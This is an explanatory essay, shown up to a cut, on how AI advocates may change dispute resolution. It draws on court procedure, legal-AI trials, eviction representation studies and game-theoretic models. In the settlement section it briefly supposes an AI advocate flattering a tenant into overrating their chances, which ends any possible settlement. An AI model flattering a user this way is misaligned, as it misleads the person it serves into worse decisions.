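# Dispute Resolution When Every Party Has a Powerful AI Advocate

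## How are disputes decided, and what does an AI advocate change?

Dispute resolution is how people who disagree about their rights reach an outcome, either by an agreement that ends the dispute, called a settlement, or by a ruling. An adjudicator gives the ruling, and can be a judge, jury, tribunal, arbitrator or AI system. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private adjudicator's ruling. In mediation, the mediator only helps the parties to agree and, as *Mediation and Settlement of Small Claims Cases* explains, cannot impose a decision.

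An advocate works for one party and has traditionally been a lawyer. A party to a court case who has no lawyer is called a self-represented litigant (in the United States, "pro se"). Such litigants struggle partly because of how courts work. Law professor David Freeman Engstrom blames procedures "built by lawyers for lawyers" (quoted in Stanford University, 2026). An AI advocate is an AI system that finds evidence, drafts documents, argues or negotiates for one party. Often it is just a general chatbot into which someone has pasted the other side's letters.

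How much an advocate matters depends on who gathers the evidence. Under adversarial procedure, the tradition of England and the United States, the parties gather and present the evidence and the adjudicator mostly listens. A fact that neither party raises will usually stay out of the case. Under inquisitorial procedure, more common in continental Europe, the adjudicator directs the search for evidence and questions the witnesses, so the judge may ask for an invoice that a party forgot to mention. In practice, courts combine elements of both procedures.

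### One dispute, from claim to decision

A tenant in England moves out after three years, and the landlord keeps £700 of the deposit, £450 for a stained carpet and £250 for cleaning. The tenant thinks the carpet was just old. (The people and sums are invented, but the procedure is real.) Many disputes like this end early. The Tenancy Deposit Scheme, which protects deposits and resolves disputes over them, reports that 42% of disputes in its early resolution service settled without adjudication (Property118, *Tenancy Deposit Scheme claims it is helping landlords and tenants*, 2026). In this example, the dispute goes to court.

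A good advocate turns the tenant's long grievance into a claim by picking out the few facts that matter legally, tying them to a rule and asking for the right sum. Claims of this size normally go to the small claims track, which handles disputes worth up to £10,000 and where usually neither side has a lawyer, according to *After you start civil claim*, Advicenow's guide for people without lawyers. An AI advocate would therefore mostly help people who would otherwise have no advocate. Letting agents told Propertymark, their membership body, that tenants now send well-structured complaints in many parts, some without clear merit, according to Property Reporter's *AI complaints are stretching letting agents as spurious claims increase* (2026). In *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, Edmunds interviewed a New Zealand property manager who had noticed longer and more complex tribunal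 applications, some for excessive sums. Letting agents and property managers work for landlords, and a complaint that irritates them may still be correct. But *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a similar case from the tenant's side, in which a client came to a university housing clinic with nine confidently worded and logically arranged legal grounds. The underlying problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong.

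The landlord then replies with a defence. The advocate decides what to admit or deny and looks for weaknesses in the claim. An AI advocate can produce a list of objections within minutes of receiving the claim. It can also work from the court's list of the evidence it expects. For a landlord who has kept a deposit, the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* lists an itemised account of the tenant's breaches, with supporting invoices and estimates. But an AI advocate can argue from incomplete evidence. Property Industry Eye's *AI meets inventory reports* describes deposit challenges full of phrases like "fair wear and tear" and "burden of proof", written by systems that know only what the user has supplied. If the tenant never uploads the move-in inventory, the AI can argue persuasively that a carpet was old when it was in fact new.

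Settlement talks come next. For claims made online, both parties must attend a one-hour telephone appointment at which a mediator speaks to each of them separately. The wider scheme of automatic referral to mediation is a pilot that runs until April 2027 under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE*. An advocate mostly helps by estimating the chance of winning. Say both parties think the tenant has a 60% chance of recovering the £700, and each expects a hearing to cost £100 in time and trouble. Going on is worth 0.6 × £700 − £100 = £320 to the tenant and will cost the landlord 0.6 × £700 + £100 = £520. Any payment between £320 and £520, the settlement range, suits both better than a hearing. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy point out in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* that parties can already use AI to assess the strength of a case and to plan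 strategy and settlement. Whether this helps depends on the estimate. If an AI advocate flatters the tenant into expecting a 95% chance, the tenant's minimum rises to £565, above the landlord's maximum of £520, and there is no longer a payment both would accept.

If the call fails, a judge sets a timetable. Under the standard directions, each party must send the court and the other party copies of every document it will rely on, normally 14 days before the hearing. An advocate decides which documents to include, spots what is missing and checks the other side's documents for contradictions. Language models are well suited to this work because it consists of reading and comparing. Given the papers, a model can detect that the cleaning invoice is dated before the tenant moved out.

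The hearing usually takes place in the judge's own room. In larger cases, advocates earn their reputations at the hearing by cross-examining the other side's witnesses and answering the judge's questions. The small claims rules borrow from inquisitorial procedure by letting the judge question every witness before anyone else does and restrict cross-examination to a fixed time or a particular issue. The judge then decides, normally giving brief reasons aloud. An AI advocate was probably silent during the hearing, but it can help with the work that remains, which is explaining the ruling and advising on an appeal.

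### On paper and in the courtroom

That silence is partly due to the rules. In an English small claim, a lawyer or a "lay representative", meaning any other person, may speak for a party, but software is neither. News On the Block's *Can I use ChatGPT (or any other AI) to represent me* (2026) considers the same question for the property tribunal in England. It concludes that AI may research and draft but may not represent a party, because it is not a legal person, nobody can question it about its submissions, and the tribunal cannot punish it. In California, according to the Superior Court of Santa Barbara's *Small Claims Self-Help*, parties to a small claim may take a lawyer's advice but must speak for themselves, except on appeal. An AI advocate can easily fill that advisory role.

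At a hearing in November 2026, a lawyer in an employment case typed the judge's questions into a chatbot on his phone and read out the replies. The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel of the federal court in southern Illinois, wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court". She imposed no sanction but barred the practice in her courtroom (Davis 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). The lawyer maintained that he had used AI responsibly. The new rule, reproduced in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone* (Wilkins 2026), covers self-represented litigants as well as attorneys. It burdens self-represented litigants more, because those who prepared everything with AI must then argue without an advocate, while a represented party still has a lawyer.

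There is also some evidence that AI lawyers are weaker at courtroom advocacy than at drafting. *LegalWorld* (2026) put them through a simulated lawsuit from first consultation to trial, and every model scored lower on advocacy (keeping to the pleaded position, using the evidence, legal reasoning) than on drafting. The comparison is rough because the drafting score includes easy items such as naming the parties correctly. The courtroom score also rates written trial statements, so it doesn't show how an AI advocate would handle a live witness who hesitates.

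In practice, people use AI mainly for drafting and research, and it is less reliable at research. AI systems explain settled law very well. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a blind comparison in which professors wrote 40 questions on contract law and rated the answers without knowing their source. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor in the study, and the raters flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. Finding every authority that controls a particular problem is harder. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models search tools and 413 expert-written research questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9%. The marking was strict, because one missing authority can make an answer unusable, and stronger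 models have appeared since. Still, the models that took more steps and cost more to run were not more accurate, so paying for a longer search does not ensure a more reliable answer.

Such mistakes reach tribunals. In *Holloway v Beckles*, a property case from August 2025, a leaseholder without a lawyer cited three cases that did not exist. The tribunal accepted that this was unintentional but still made a costs order of £750, more than the sum at stake in the deposit example.

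Benchmarks probably overstate how good AI advocates are because, as *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, they test reasoning on facts that a lawyer has already sorted. The tenant with the carpet has a phone full of unsorted messages and doesn't know which ones matter.

### Two trials of AI-assisted legal work

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much AI helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises an early one that gave 59 law students drafting assignments and let some use GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work hardly changed.

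Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the exercise with newer tools and got a different result. They tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. Each of the 127 students, from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, did six tasks, such as writing a client email, writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. They did two tasks unaided, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, allocated at random (Needham, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 2025). The tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%, and raised quality in four. In the 2025 preprint, quality rose by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI (LawSites, *Another New Study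 of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). The gains came in litigation work, and there were none in drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both made the students' work clearer, better organised and more professional. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and accuracy clearly improved only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document in front of them. The o1-preview work contained 11 invented facts or sources, compared with 3 in the Vincent AI work. An adjudicator reading such work would see arguments that were better presented but not reliably more correct. Current models may well be more accurate than these 2024 tools, but the trial gives adjudicators a reason not to treat polish as a sign of accuracy.

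A second trial, from 2026, suggests that AI may also narrow the gap between strong and weak advocates. About 100 Minnesota students wrote a memo synthesising a packet of legal materials, answered multiple-choice questions on it, applied the law to a client's problem in a second memo and then revised that memo. One group had AI for the first and last tasks and the other only for the last, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that synthesis was 50% to 70% better with AI, and that the students who had it for that task stayed ahead on the later work that everyone did unaided. In the revision stage, weak memos tended to improve and strong ones sometimes got worse. This last result deserves caution because everyone had AI by then, with no unaided group for comparison, and imperfect grading alone would make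 some high scores fall and some low ones rise.

Neither trial included an opponent. Both measured how AI affects one person's work, but the outcome of a lawsuit depends on how a judge or jury responds to the work of both sides.

### Two hypotheses and three changes

Capable advocates on both sides may expose each other's errors and so help the adjudicator decide better. In the deposit case, the landlord's AI advocate produces the inventory that the tenant left out, and the tenant's AI advocate points out that the cleaning invoice has the wrong date. The judge then has a more accurate account than either party wanted to give. This exposure hypothesis holds only if each side can demonstrate the other's errors and has the documents to do so, and if the adjudicator has time to follow the exchange.

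The rival view is that each side's extra effort cancels the other's, so volume and delay grow while outcomes stay the same. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make this case in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* by separating outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, such as a resolved dispute. If the result depends on being better than the opponent, making both sides more productive only increases the work needed to reach the same result. Their precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties demand documents from each other. Computers made documents far easier to search but also multiplied them, and litigators used the extra volume to run up each other's costs. One association of civil defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial, though its members' clients often pay for that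 production, so it had reason to complain. Curl and colleagues admit that the evidence on discovery is too thin for firm causal claims. They also consider the reply that more work may help courts reach the right answer, but doubt that the benefit would justify the cost.

The cancellation and exposure hypotheses can both be partly true, since disputes might become more expensive and slightly better decided. If exposure dominates, decisions should follow the facts more closely once both sides have AI advocates. If cancellation dominates, parties with the same merits should win as often as before, but their disputes should take longer and produce more pages.

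AI in court can give one side an advocate, give both sides one, or make the advocates on both sides stronger. These three changes are often conflated, but a crude calculation can separate them if we assume that each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, measured in hours of unaided work. This assumption is the simplest form of what economists call a contest model.

| Situation | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | Tenant's chance | Total for the judge to absorb |
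|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advocates | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10 |
| Only the tenant gains an AI advocate | 20 | 5 | 80% | 25 |
| Both gain one | 20 | 20 | 50% | 40 |
| Both AI advocates become stronger | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 |

The table expresses the cancellation hypothesis as arithmetic and leaves out the merits of the case, so it cannot count as evidence against exposure. It does show that the effect of giving one side an AI advocate can be a poor guide to the effect of giving both sides one. A tenant who gains an AI advocate while the landlord has none may win far more often, but that advantage can vanish when the landlord's agent uses the same chatbot. Early effects in the courts may well be one-sided. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation in US federal courts has grown most in suits that need a lot of drafting.

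Each further improvement in advocacy may also add less than the last. The judge learns something new when a tenant who would have said nothing produces the photographs. If both sides already have competent help and each upgrades to a better model, they can always write more, but there may be little left to find in a dispute about one carpet. Giving each side an AI advocate also doesn't make the sides equal. In the November 2026 ranking by Vals AI (2026), which tests models on producing finished legal work, the five lowest-placed models each scored under 5%. A tenant relying on one of those would have almost no useful help against a landlord with a leading model.

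## How much does it matter when only one side has a lawyer?

American eviction courts are a good place to study this question because normally only one side has a lawyer there. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports that in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, 91% of landlords but only 5% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases.

Simply comparing tenants who have lawyers with tenants who don't would be misleading. People who find a lawyer may also be better at keeping receipts, and a lawyer with too many applicants may choose those with the best cases. Greiner and Pattanayak, in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies of legal representation and trusted only two, both randomised. Legal aid offices rarely have enough lawyers for everyone who asks, so researchers can use a lottery to decide who is offered one. The two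 groups then differ only by chance, apart from the offer. Since most landlords already have a lawyer, the randomised trials in eviction cases mainly test what happens when the weaker side gets one too.

### Two Massachusetts courts

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) followed 129 tenants facing eviction in a district court. Most had attended a session that explained the process and helped them fill in their answer to the landlord's claim and a request for discovery. This is limited or "unbundled" help, in which a lawyer assists with only part of a case. A lottery then offered 76 of the tenants full representation, in which a lawyer takes on the whole case. The other 53 received no such offer.

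*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports a sister trial of 184 cases in a specialist housing court. Tenants in 85 cases got an offer of full representation. Tenants in the other 99 got a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who could negotiate in the hallway and in mediation on the day of a hearing but could not argue before the judge. Lawyers spent about 12.4 hours on each case in the first group and at most 1.7 hours on each in the second.

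| Average result | District court, offered a lawyer | District court, no offer | Housing court, offered a lawyer | Housing court, limited help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their home | 66% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| Months of rent saved | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Tenant's motions before judgment | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The offer of a lawyer made a very large difference in the district court, but in the housing court, seven times as many lawyer hours had no detectable effect on any outcome. The housing court trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its estimates make it unlikely that the offer changed the share of tenants who kept their homes by more than about nine percentage points.

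We can't tell from either trial which tenants should have won. If the district court's tenants had sound defences that they couldn't present alone, lawyers made the decisions more accurate. If the lawyers mostly wore landlords down, they shifted money and homes from landlords to tenants without improving the decisions.

### Benefit appeals

Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial was even less encouraging. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office supervised by faculty, offered to represent people claiming unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. These claimants were appealing to an administrative law judge, who hears the case afresh. The offer had no statistically significant effect on their chance of winning, but it delayed the proceedings by about two weeks.

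That delay probably did some harm. The state had wrongly refused about a third of the bureau's clients at first, and they would eventually win, so free help may have delayed their first payment. Greiner and Pattanayak stress that the bureau's work was good. Its clients may have been capable enough to manage alone, the hearings may have been easy for people without lawyers, or the issues may have been too simple for an advocate to add much.

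### Memphis, before and after the rental aid ended

The Memphis trial was much larger. Caspi and Rafkin compared 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer with 833 who received only an email with basic information about their rights. The main outcome was an eviction judgment, the court order that confirms an eviction. Within 180 days of the landlord's filing, 61% of the comparison group had a judgment against them.

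The offer reduced that figure by 13.9 percentage points. But some tenants never took up the offer, and it raised the share with a lawyer from the programme by only 61 points. Dividing 13.9 by 0.61 gives a reduction of about 23 points for tenants who got a lawyer because of the offer, close to the paper's estimate of 22.5.

During the first part of the trial, a $100 million pandemic programme was paying off overdue rent in Memphis, and a lawyer could offer the landlord quick payment from it if they dropped the case. While the fund was open, having a lawyer cut judgments by 37 points. After it closed at the end of 2022, the effect fell to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the data are also consistent with a benefit of around 21 points. Lawyers still reduced judgments in the first 30 days by 19 points, because they delayed cases by about three weeks on average.

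The closure of the fund wasn't random, so something else might have changed in Memphis at the same time. To check this, Caspi and Rafkin looked at the period when the fund was open and adjusted for which tenants had received money. The adjustment explained between 41% and 72% of the difference between the two periods, depending on the statistical model. Rental aid therefore probably accounted for a large part of the difference, but not all of it.

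Tennessee law helps to explain why lawyers needed the rental assistance money. A tenant who owes any rent can face eviction and has few defences beyond procedural objections. In the Proof Over Precedent podcast episode *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), Caspi said that lawyers need "tools in their toolbox". Greiner, the host, suggested that new legal defences could also serve as tools.

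Tenants wanted lawyers anyway. In a survey with real stakes, conducted after the fund had closed, they valued a lawyer at $691 on average, about twice what one cost. When asked why, 63% mentioned less stress, and only 39% thought a lawyer could fight the eviction in court.

### New York and the price of delay

A lottery for a few hundred tenants can't show what happens when tenants across a whole city get lawyers. New York began offering free legal help to tenants in eviction court in 2017 and phased the programme in by ZIP code. Before then, about 1% of tenants had a lawyer, compared with at least 95% of landlords. The economists Cassidy and Currie used the gradual rollout as a natural experiment and found that legal help reduced the rate of eviction orders by 32 percentage points and lengthened cases by nearly three months. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) report these results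 in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* and examine who bore the cost.

They compared rental listings on either side of the borders between ZIP codes that joined the programme at different times. Within two years, advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month, or 0.9% to 1.6%, and they rose more where evictions had been more common. A tenant who stays three extra months without paying gains housing at the landlord's expense, but the landlord also bears legal fees and hassle, and apparently passes some of the total cost on to other tenants. They estimated that tenants as a group ended up slightly worse off, by the equivalent of nearly $12 a month per household.

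The rent increase is better established than the net loss, because the estimate of the loss also depends on a model of how much tenants value protection against bad luck. Collinson and colleagues calculate that the benefits in court would have to be more than twice as large for tenants to gain overall. Abramson (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a model of the rental market in which landlords may charge higher rents when tenants' defaults cost them more.

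### Why the results differ so much

The comparison groups partly explain the different results. The comparison group in the Memphis trial had almost no help, while those in the Massachusetts trials already had their forms in order. In the housing court, many people in the comparison group also had a lawyer beside them during negotiations. The null result there shows only that ten more hours of legal help added nothing measurable to a clinic and some help on the day.

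The court also matters. In the housing court, almost no case reached the judge until the parties had met with a Housing Specialist, a court employee who investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If that failed, the judge pressed the parties to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had a hearing with evidence. Greiner and colleagues consider two explanations: the court may have been so accessible that tenants hardly needed a lawyer, or the pressure to settle may have left lawyers no room to help. They note that only a third of housing court tenants kept their homes, with or without a lawyer, about the same share as among district court tenants who got no offer of a lawyer.

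An older experiment supports this. In 1972 Stapleton and Teitelbaum reported what happened when juveniles in two American courts were offered lawyers. In one court, the share found delinquent fell from 56% to 40%. In the other, where procedure was informal and the judge dominated, the offer had no discernible effect. The researchers concluded that judges there had discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

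But comparing the two Massachusetts trials is risky because they differed in other ways that could have affected the results. The district court's legal aid office wrote to tenants itself and put forward only cases in which it thought a lawyer could change the result. The housing court's office waited for tenants to call and did not screen cases this way. Its lawyers also avoided confrontation, which is consistent with the low numbers of motions and jury demands in the table.

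The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur combined 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases and found that lawyers' deep knowledge of the law explained little of their effect. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Attorneys in civil courts make bigger impact working the system*, lawyers helped by knowing which document to file where and how to phrase it. In a Jotwell review of Sandefur's article, Sida Liu adds that lawyers made the biggest difference in the least complex fields of law. Trained advocates without a law degree did somewhat worse than lawyers, but that gap was much smaller than the one between lawyers and people who represented themselves.

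Sandefur also found that a lawyer's mere presence could make a busy court follow its own rules. She describes some high-volume courts as "lawless" until a lawyer appears for the person who usually has none.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Few of the 17 studies can have been randomised, so they probably have the selection problems that Greiner and Pattanayak describe. The finding about procedure fits other evidence, though. In Memphis, two full-time housing lawyers shared the work with 14 outside lawyers, some from fields like estate law, who had received only brief training. The specialists obtained more postponements, but their clients did not have significantly fewer eviction judgments. (Availability, not a lottery, mostly determined who got which lawyer.)

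Finally, an advocate can only find other help if that help exists. In the Proof Over Precedent interview, Rafkin estimated that the presence of rental aid explains a little over half of the variation between eviction studies. Brodie and Bowman (2023) propose sending cases about unpaid rent to rental aid programmes, with non-lawyers helping tenants apply, and saving lawyers for disputed facts and new questions of law.

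Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a Californian trial of legal help in eviction cases. Collinson and colleagues consider it large enough to show convincingly that the help had no effect on eviction orders. Caspi and Rafkin find it hard to interpret and have doubts about its validity.

### The advantages of playing often

Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that many landlords would still have an edge even if every tenant had a good lawyer. He distinguished one-shotters, who rarely go to court, from repeat players, who go all the time. A tenant fights a deposit dispute over about £700, but an agency that handles hundreds of deposits can also use the dispute to prepare for the next one. The agency can rewrite its inventory form after losing a case, settle claims that might create a bad precedent, and fight those that might create a good one. *Do the "Haves"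 Still Come Out Ahead* (1999) explains that repeat players can also benefit from informal relations with judges and court clerks.

Court results are consistent with this. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* cites studies of American trial courts in which governments did better than businesses, which did better than individuals. But richer parties may also have stronger cases, or choose more carefully which cases to fight. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat play itself was important.

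A more recent comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of a lawyer's experience with evictions, because it includes only landlords' lawyers. Pish (2026), in *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions*, describes research on 2,373 of them in Massachusetts. Those who handled many evictions finished their cases faster than those who handled few, and obtained more money and more completed evictions. They also worked more often for corporate landlords, so the clients may account for some of the difference.

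Technology could widen the gap. Engstrom and Engstrom argue in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* that the most powerful tools depend on private data about past claims, which repeat players have and their opponents don't. Their main example is Colossus, software that large American car insurers use to value injury claims. Insurers reportedly settle these claims for about 20% less than before they adopted it.

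Engstrom and Engstrom also describe a set of tools, which they call the "Walmart Suite", that drafts court papers and predicts outcomes in recurring disputes such as falls in shops. A company that can tell strong claims from weak ones can settle the strong ones quietly and take the weak ones to judgment, which they call the "litigation of losers". Claimants then lose more often in published decisions than they would if all claims were judged. An AI advocate that learns from those decisions might advise the next claimant to accept too little, while the company's system has data on the settlements.

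Cheap chatbots have since given one-shotters much better drafting and research, which weakens the argument somewhat. They haven't given them the settlement files.

### Is an AI advocate more like a form or a lawyer?

An AI advocate has some features of both kinds of help. Where the rules bar it from speaking, it gives only limited help. It can complete the tenant's answer, request documents and ask for a postponement, but nobody speaks for the tenant in the hallway or the courtroom. However, its hours aren't limited, and for very little money it can now do much of what the housing court's lawyers did in their 12.4 hours, such as researching the law and preparing to negotiate.

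The nearest human equivalent to a chatbot in these trials is probably the Memphis counsellor. About 200 tenants who had lost the lottery for a lawyer instead got a social worker or law student who coached them but never went to court or contacted the landlord. Caspi said in the podcast interview that this was not enough to replace a lawyer. The evidence is weak, because many of these tenants heard from a counsellor only long after their court case, while a chatbot can answer the night before the hearing.

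In the district court, tenants with and without an offer of a lawyer demanded juries at similar rates, yet most of those without an offer lost their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that a threat of a jury trial is more credible coming from a lawyer. An AI advocate can write an equally good jury demand, but the landlord's lawyer may still expect the tenant to struggle at trial and so offer less to settle.

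This suggests that AI advocates should help tenants most where people lose because of a missing form or a missed deadline. In Washington State, which gives poorer tenants a right to a lawyer, nearly 40% of eviction cases filed in early 2024 still ended in default, typically because the tenant had not responded properly or reached a lawyer (PRB's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits*). An AI advocate can draft a response in minutes, but only if the tenant thinks to ask. The trials provide little evidence of this benefit because everyone in them had already sought help.

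When a tenant owes the rent and has few legal defences, the results from Memphis after 2022 suggest that an AI advocate will gain the tenant a few more weeks in the home but won't prevent the eviction. In courts like the housing court, an AI advocate may do about as well as a lawyer, because lawyers achieved so little there. Where lawyers succeed by being ready for trial, it will probably do worse until it can speak at the hearing. If Sandefur is right that procedure matters more than legal knowledge, a model that reasons better about the law may not win many more ordinary cases than one that reliably files the right form. These predictions are based on evidence about human advocates, so the win rates of litigants who already use AI will be a better test.

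New York's experience may matter more as AI advocates spread. Its programme needed public money and a lawyer for each client, which limited how many tenants could delay an eviction, but software has no such limit. If most tenants could postpone their cases for almost nothing, each would gain some time, but landlords would bear the cost of many more months of unpaid rent and would probably raise rents to recover part of it.

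## What happens to costs and outcomes when both sides have advocates?

The eviction trials mostly gave lawyers to tenants whose landlords already had one, so they can't show how much less an advocate helps when the opponent hires one too. Measuring that requires a mix of disputes in which neither side, one side or both sides have a lawyer. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) combines four sets of such cases with a simple theory of why people hire lawyers whose effects cancel out.

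### Why both sides hire

The theory starts with an arbitrator deciding a pay dispute between an employer and a union. Suppose a lawyer shifts the expected award by an amount a in the client's favour and charges a fee x, and that the effects of two opposing lawyers cancel out. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with a dispute without lawyers, with the employer's result first in each cell.

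| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | 0, 0 | −a, a − x |
| Employer has a lawyer | a − x, −a | −x, −x |

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and moves the award by $50,000 in the client's favor. If the employer has no lawyer, the union gains $40,000 by hiring one. If the employer has a lawyer, the union loses $10,000 by hiring one and $50,000 by going without. The union is better off hiring in both cases, and the same is true for the employer. Both therefore hire, the award stays where it was, and each side is $10,000 poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice, whatever the other does, leaves both worse off. It arises whenever a lawyer moves the award by more than the lawyer costs.

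Both sides would save money by agreeing not to bring lawyers. Parties who deal with each other for years sometimes do this. For example, some union contracts provide for "expedited arbitration", which usually bans lawyers and sets no precedent. Two drivers in a car accident have no chance to make such an agreement beforehand.

An agreement not to use AI advocates would be harder to enforce than one not to use lawyers, because the other side can see a lawyer in the room but not a chatbot consulted the night before. But Ashenfelter and colleagues point out that the dilemma depends on a head start, since neither side would gain by hiring first if the other could copy it instantly. A party can get an AI advocate within minutes of suspecting that its opponent has one, so any head start should be short.

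### Four sets of cases

The main data come from New Jersey. From 1978 to 1995, police officers and firefighters who could not agree on a contract with their local government normally went to final-offer arbitration, where each side proposes a pay rise and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Ashenfelter and colleagues found 814 cases with a record of who had a lawyer. They compared these cases with earlier researchers' data on 755 grievances over dismissals, small lawsuits that a Pittsburgh court sent to arbitration, and custody disputes in two Californian counties.

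| Dispute and result | Neither side has a lawyer | Only the party in the first column has one | Only its opponent has one | Both have one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pay: employer wins | 41% | 71% | 19% | 45% |
| Dismissals: union wins | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Pittsburgh: share of the claim that the claimant recovers | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |
| California: mother gets physical custody | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |

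In New Jersey, having a lawyer made a large difference when the other side had none. When both sides had lawyers, employers won 45% of cases, statistically indistinguishable from the 41% they won when neither side had one. The dismissal and Pittsburgh data have the same pattern.

In the 620 New Jersey cases with recorded offers, Ashenfelter and colleagues found that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, even with the offers held constant. They controlled for the offers because a modest offer is more likely to win, so lawyers might otherwise seem effective just because their clients made modest offers.

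That was almost certainly worth the fee. The two offers were typically about two percentage points of pay apart, so a 25-point better chance was worth roughly half a percentage point. A lasting 1% rise was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, which makes the lawyer worth about $1,250 per officer. Fees were around $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. On these figures, a dozen officers would be enough to justify a lawyer on either side. (Ashenfelter and colleagues say five to ten.)

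The Pittsburgh figures fit the theory less neatly. If the claimant's lawyer takes a third of the award, as is traditional in America, a claimant facing a defendant without a lawyer keeps 55% of the claim with a lawyer and 60% without. Against a defendant with a lawyer, the claimant keeps 43% with a lawyer and only 24% without. So a claimant gains from hiring a lawyer only if the defendant has one. But the defendant has a strong reason to hire one, because doing so cuts an unrepresented claimant's award from 60% of the claim to 24%. When both have lawyers, the claimant keeps 43% of the claim instead of the 60% they would keep if neither did, and the defendant pays a slightly larger award plus a legal bill.

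Over time, the parties in New Jersey behaved as the theory predicts. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995. By the end, unions and employers each used lawyers about 90% of the time. Unions had started using lawyers earlier, and employers caught up, perhaps because they learned from losing. Employers new to arbitration hired a lawyer in 57% of cases, and those with at least four earlier cases hired one in 68%, although this difference could be due to chance.

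### Did the same parties win?

It is tempting to conclude that two lawyers change nothing except the bill, but the data don't quite show this.

Nobody assigned these lawyers at random, so they may have taken the stronger cases. Ashenfelter and colleagues accept this, but think it matters less for pay disputes, where a lawyer can always improve a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. It matters more for dismissals and custody, which depend on past events. Fathers who hire lawyers may also be the ones who want custody, and many of the others may not have asked for it.

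The New Jersey comparison also depends on only 61 cases in which neither side had a lawyer. Given the margin of error, the four-point difference between 41% and 45% could be anywhere from about nine points against the employers to 17 points in their favour. Having a lawyer on each side may therefore have shifted the results quite a lot.

Most importantly, the same average win rate can result from different decisions. Imagine 200 disputes in which the employer deserves to win 100. Without lawyers, the arbitrator is right 60% of the time, so employers win 60 of the cases they should win and 40 of those they shouldn't. With lawyers on both sides, the arbitrator is right 90% of the time, so employers win 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Employers win half the cases both times, but the lawyers have reduced the number of wrong decisions from 80 to 20. The average would also stay the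 same if lawyers had increased wrong decisions from 20 to 80. Ashenfelter and colleagues suspect that having lawyers on both sides makes awards less erratic, but they doubt whether that justifies the cost.

There is some evidence that lawyers did useful work in the early years. From 1978 to 1983, employers with a lawyer offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than other employers did, which brought the two sides closer. Lawyers probably achieved this by talking their clients out of unrealistic offers. The effect disappeared after 1983 and never appeared among unions.

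By 1984 the employers had probably learned what arbitrators would accept. Most people with a deposit or employment dispute have only one in their lives, so they never get the chance to learn this. If an AI advocate tells its users when their case is weak, it could therefore keep moderating their expectations, even though lawyers in New Jersey eventually stopped doing so.

### What if each side can buy as much advocacy as it likes?

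So far we have only distinguished parties with a lawyer from those without, but parties also choose how much work to pay for. We assumed these amounts in the earlier calculation with the contest model, where each party's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. According to *Gordon Tullock's Critique of Common Law*, he thought lawsuits in the English tradition waste resources in the same way as lobbying for political favours.

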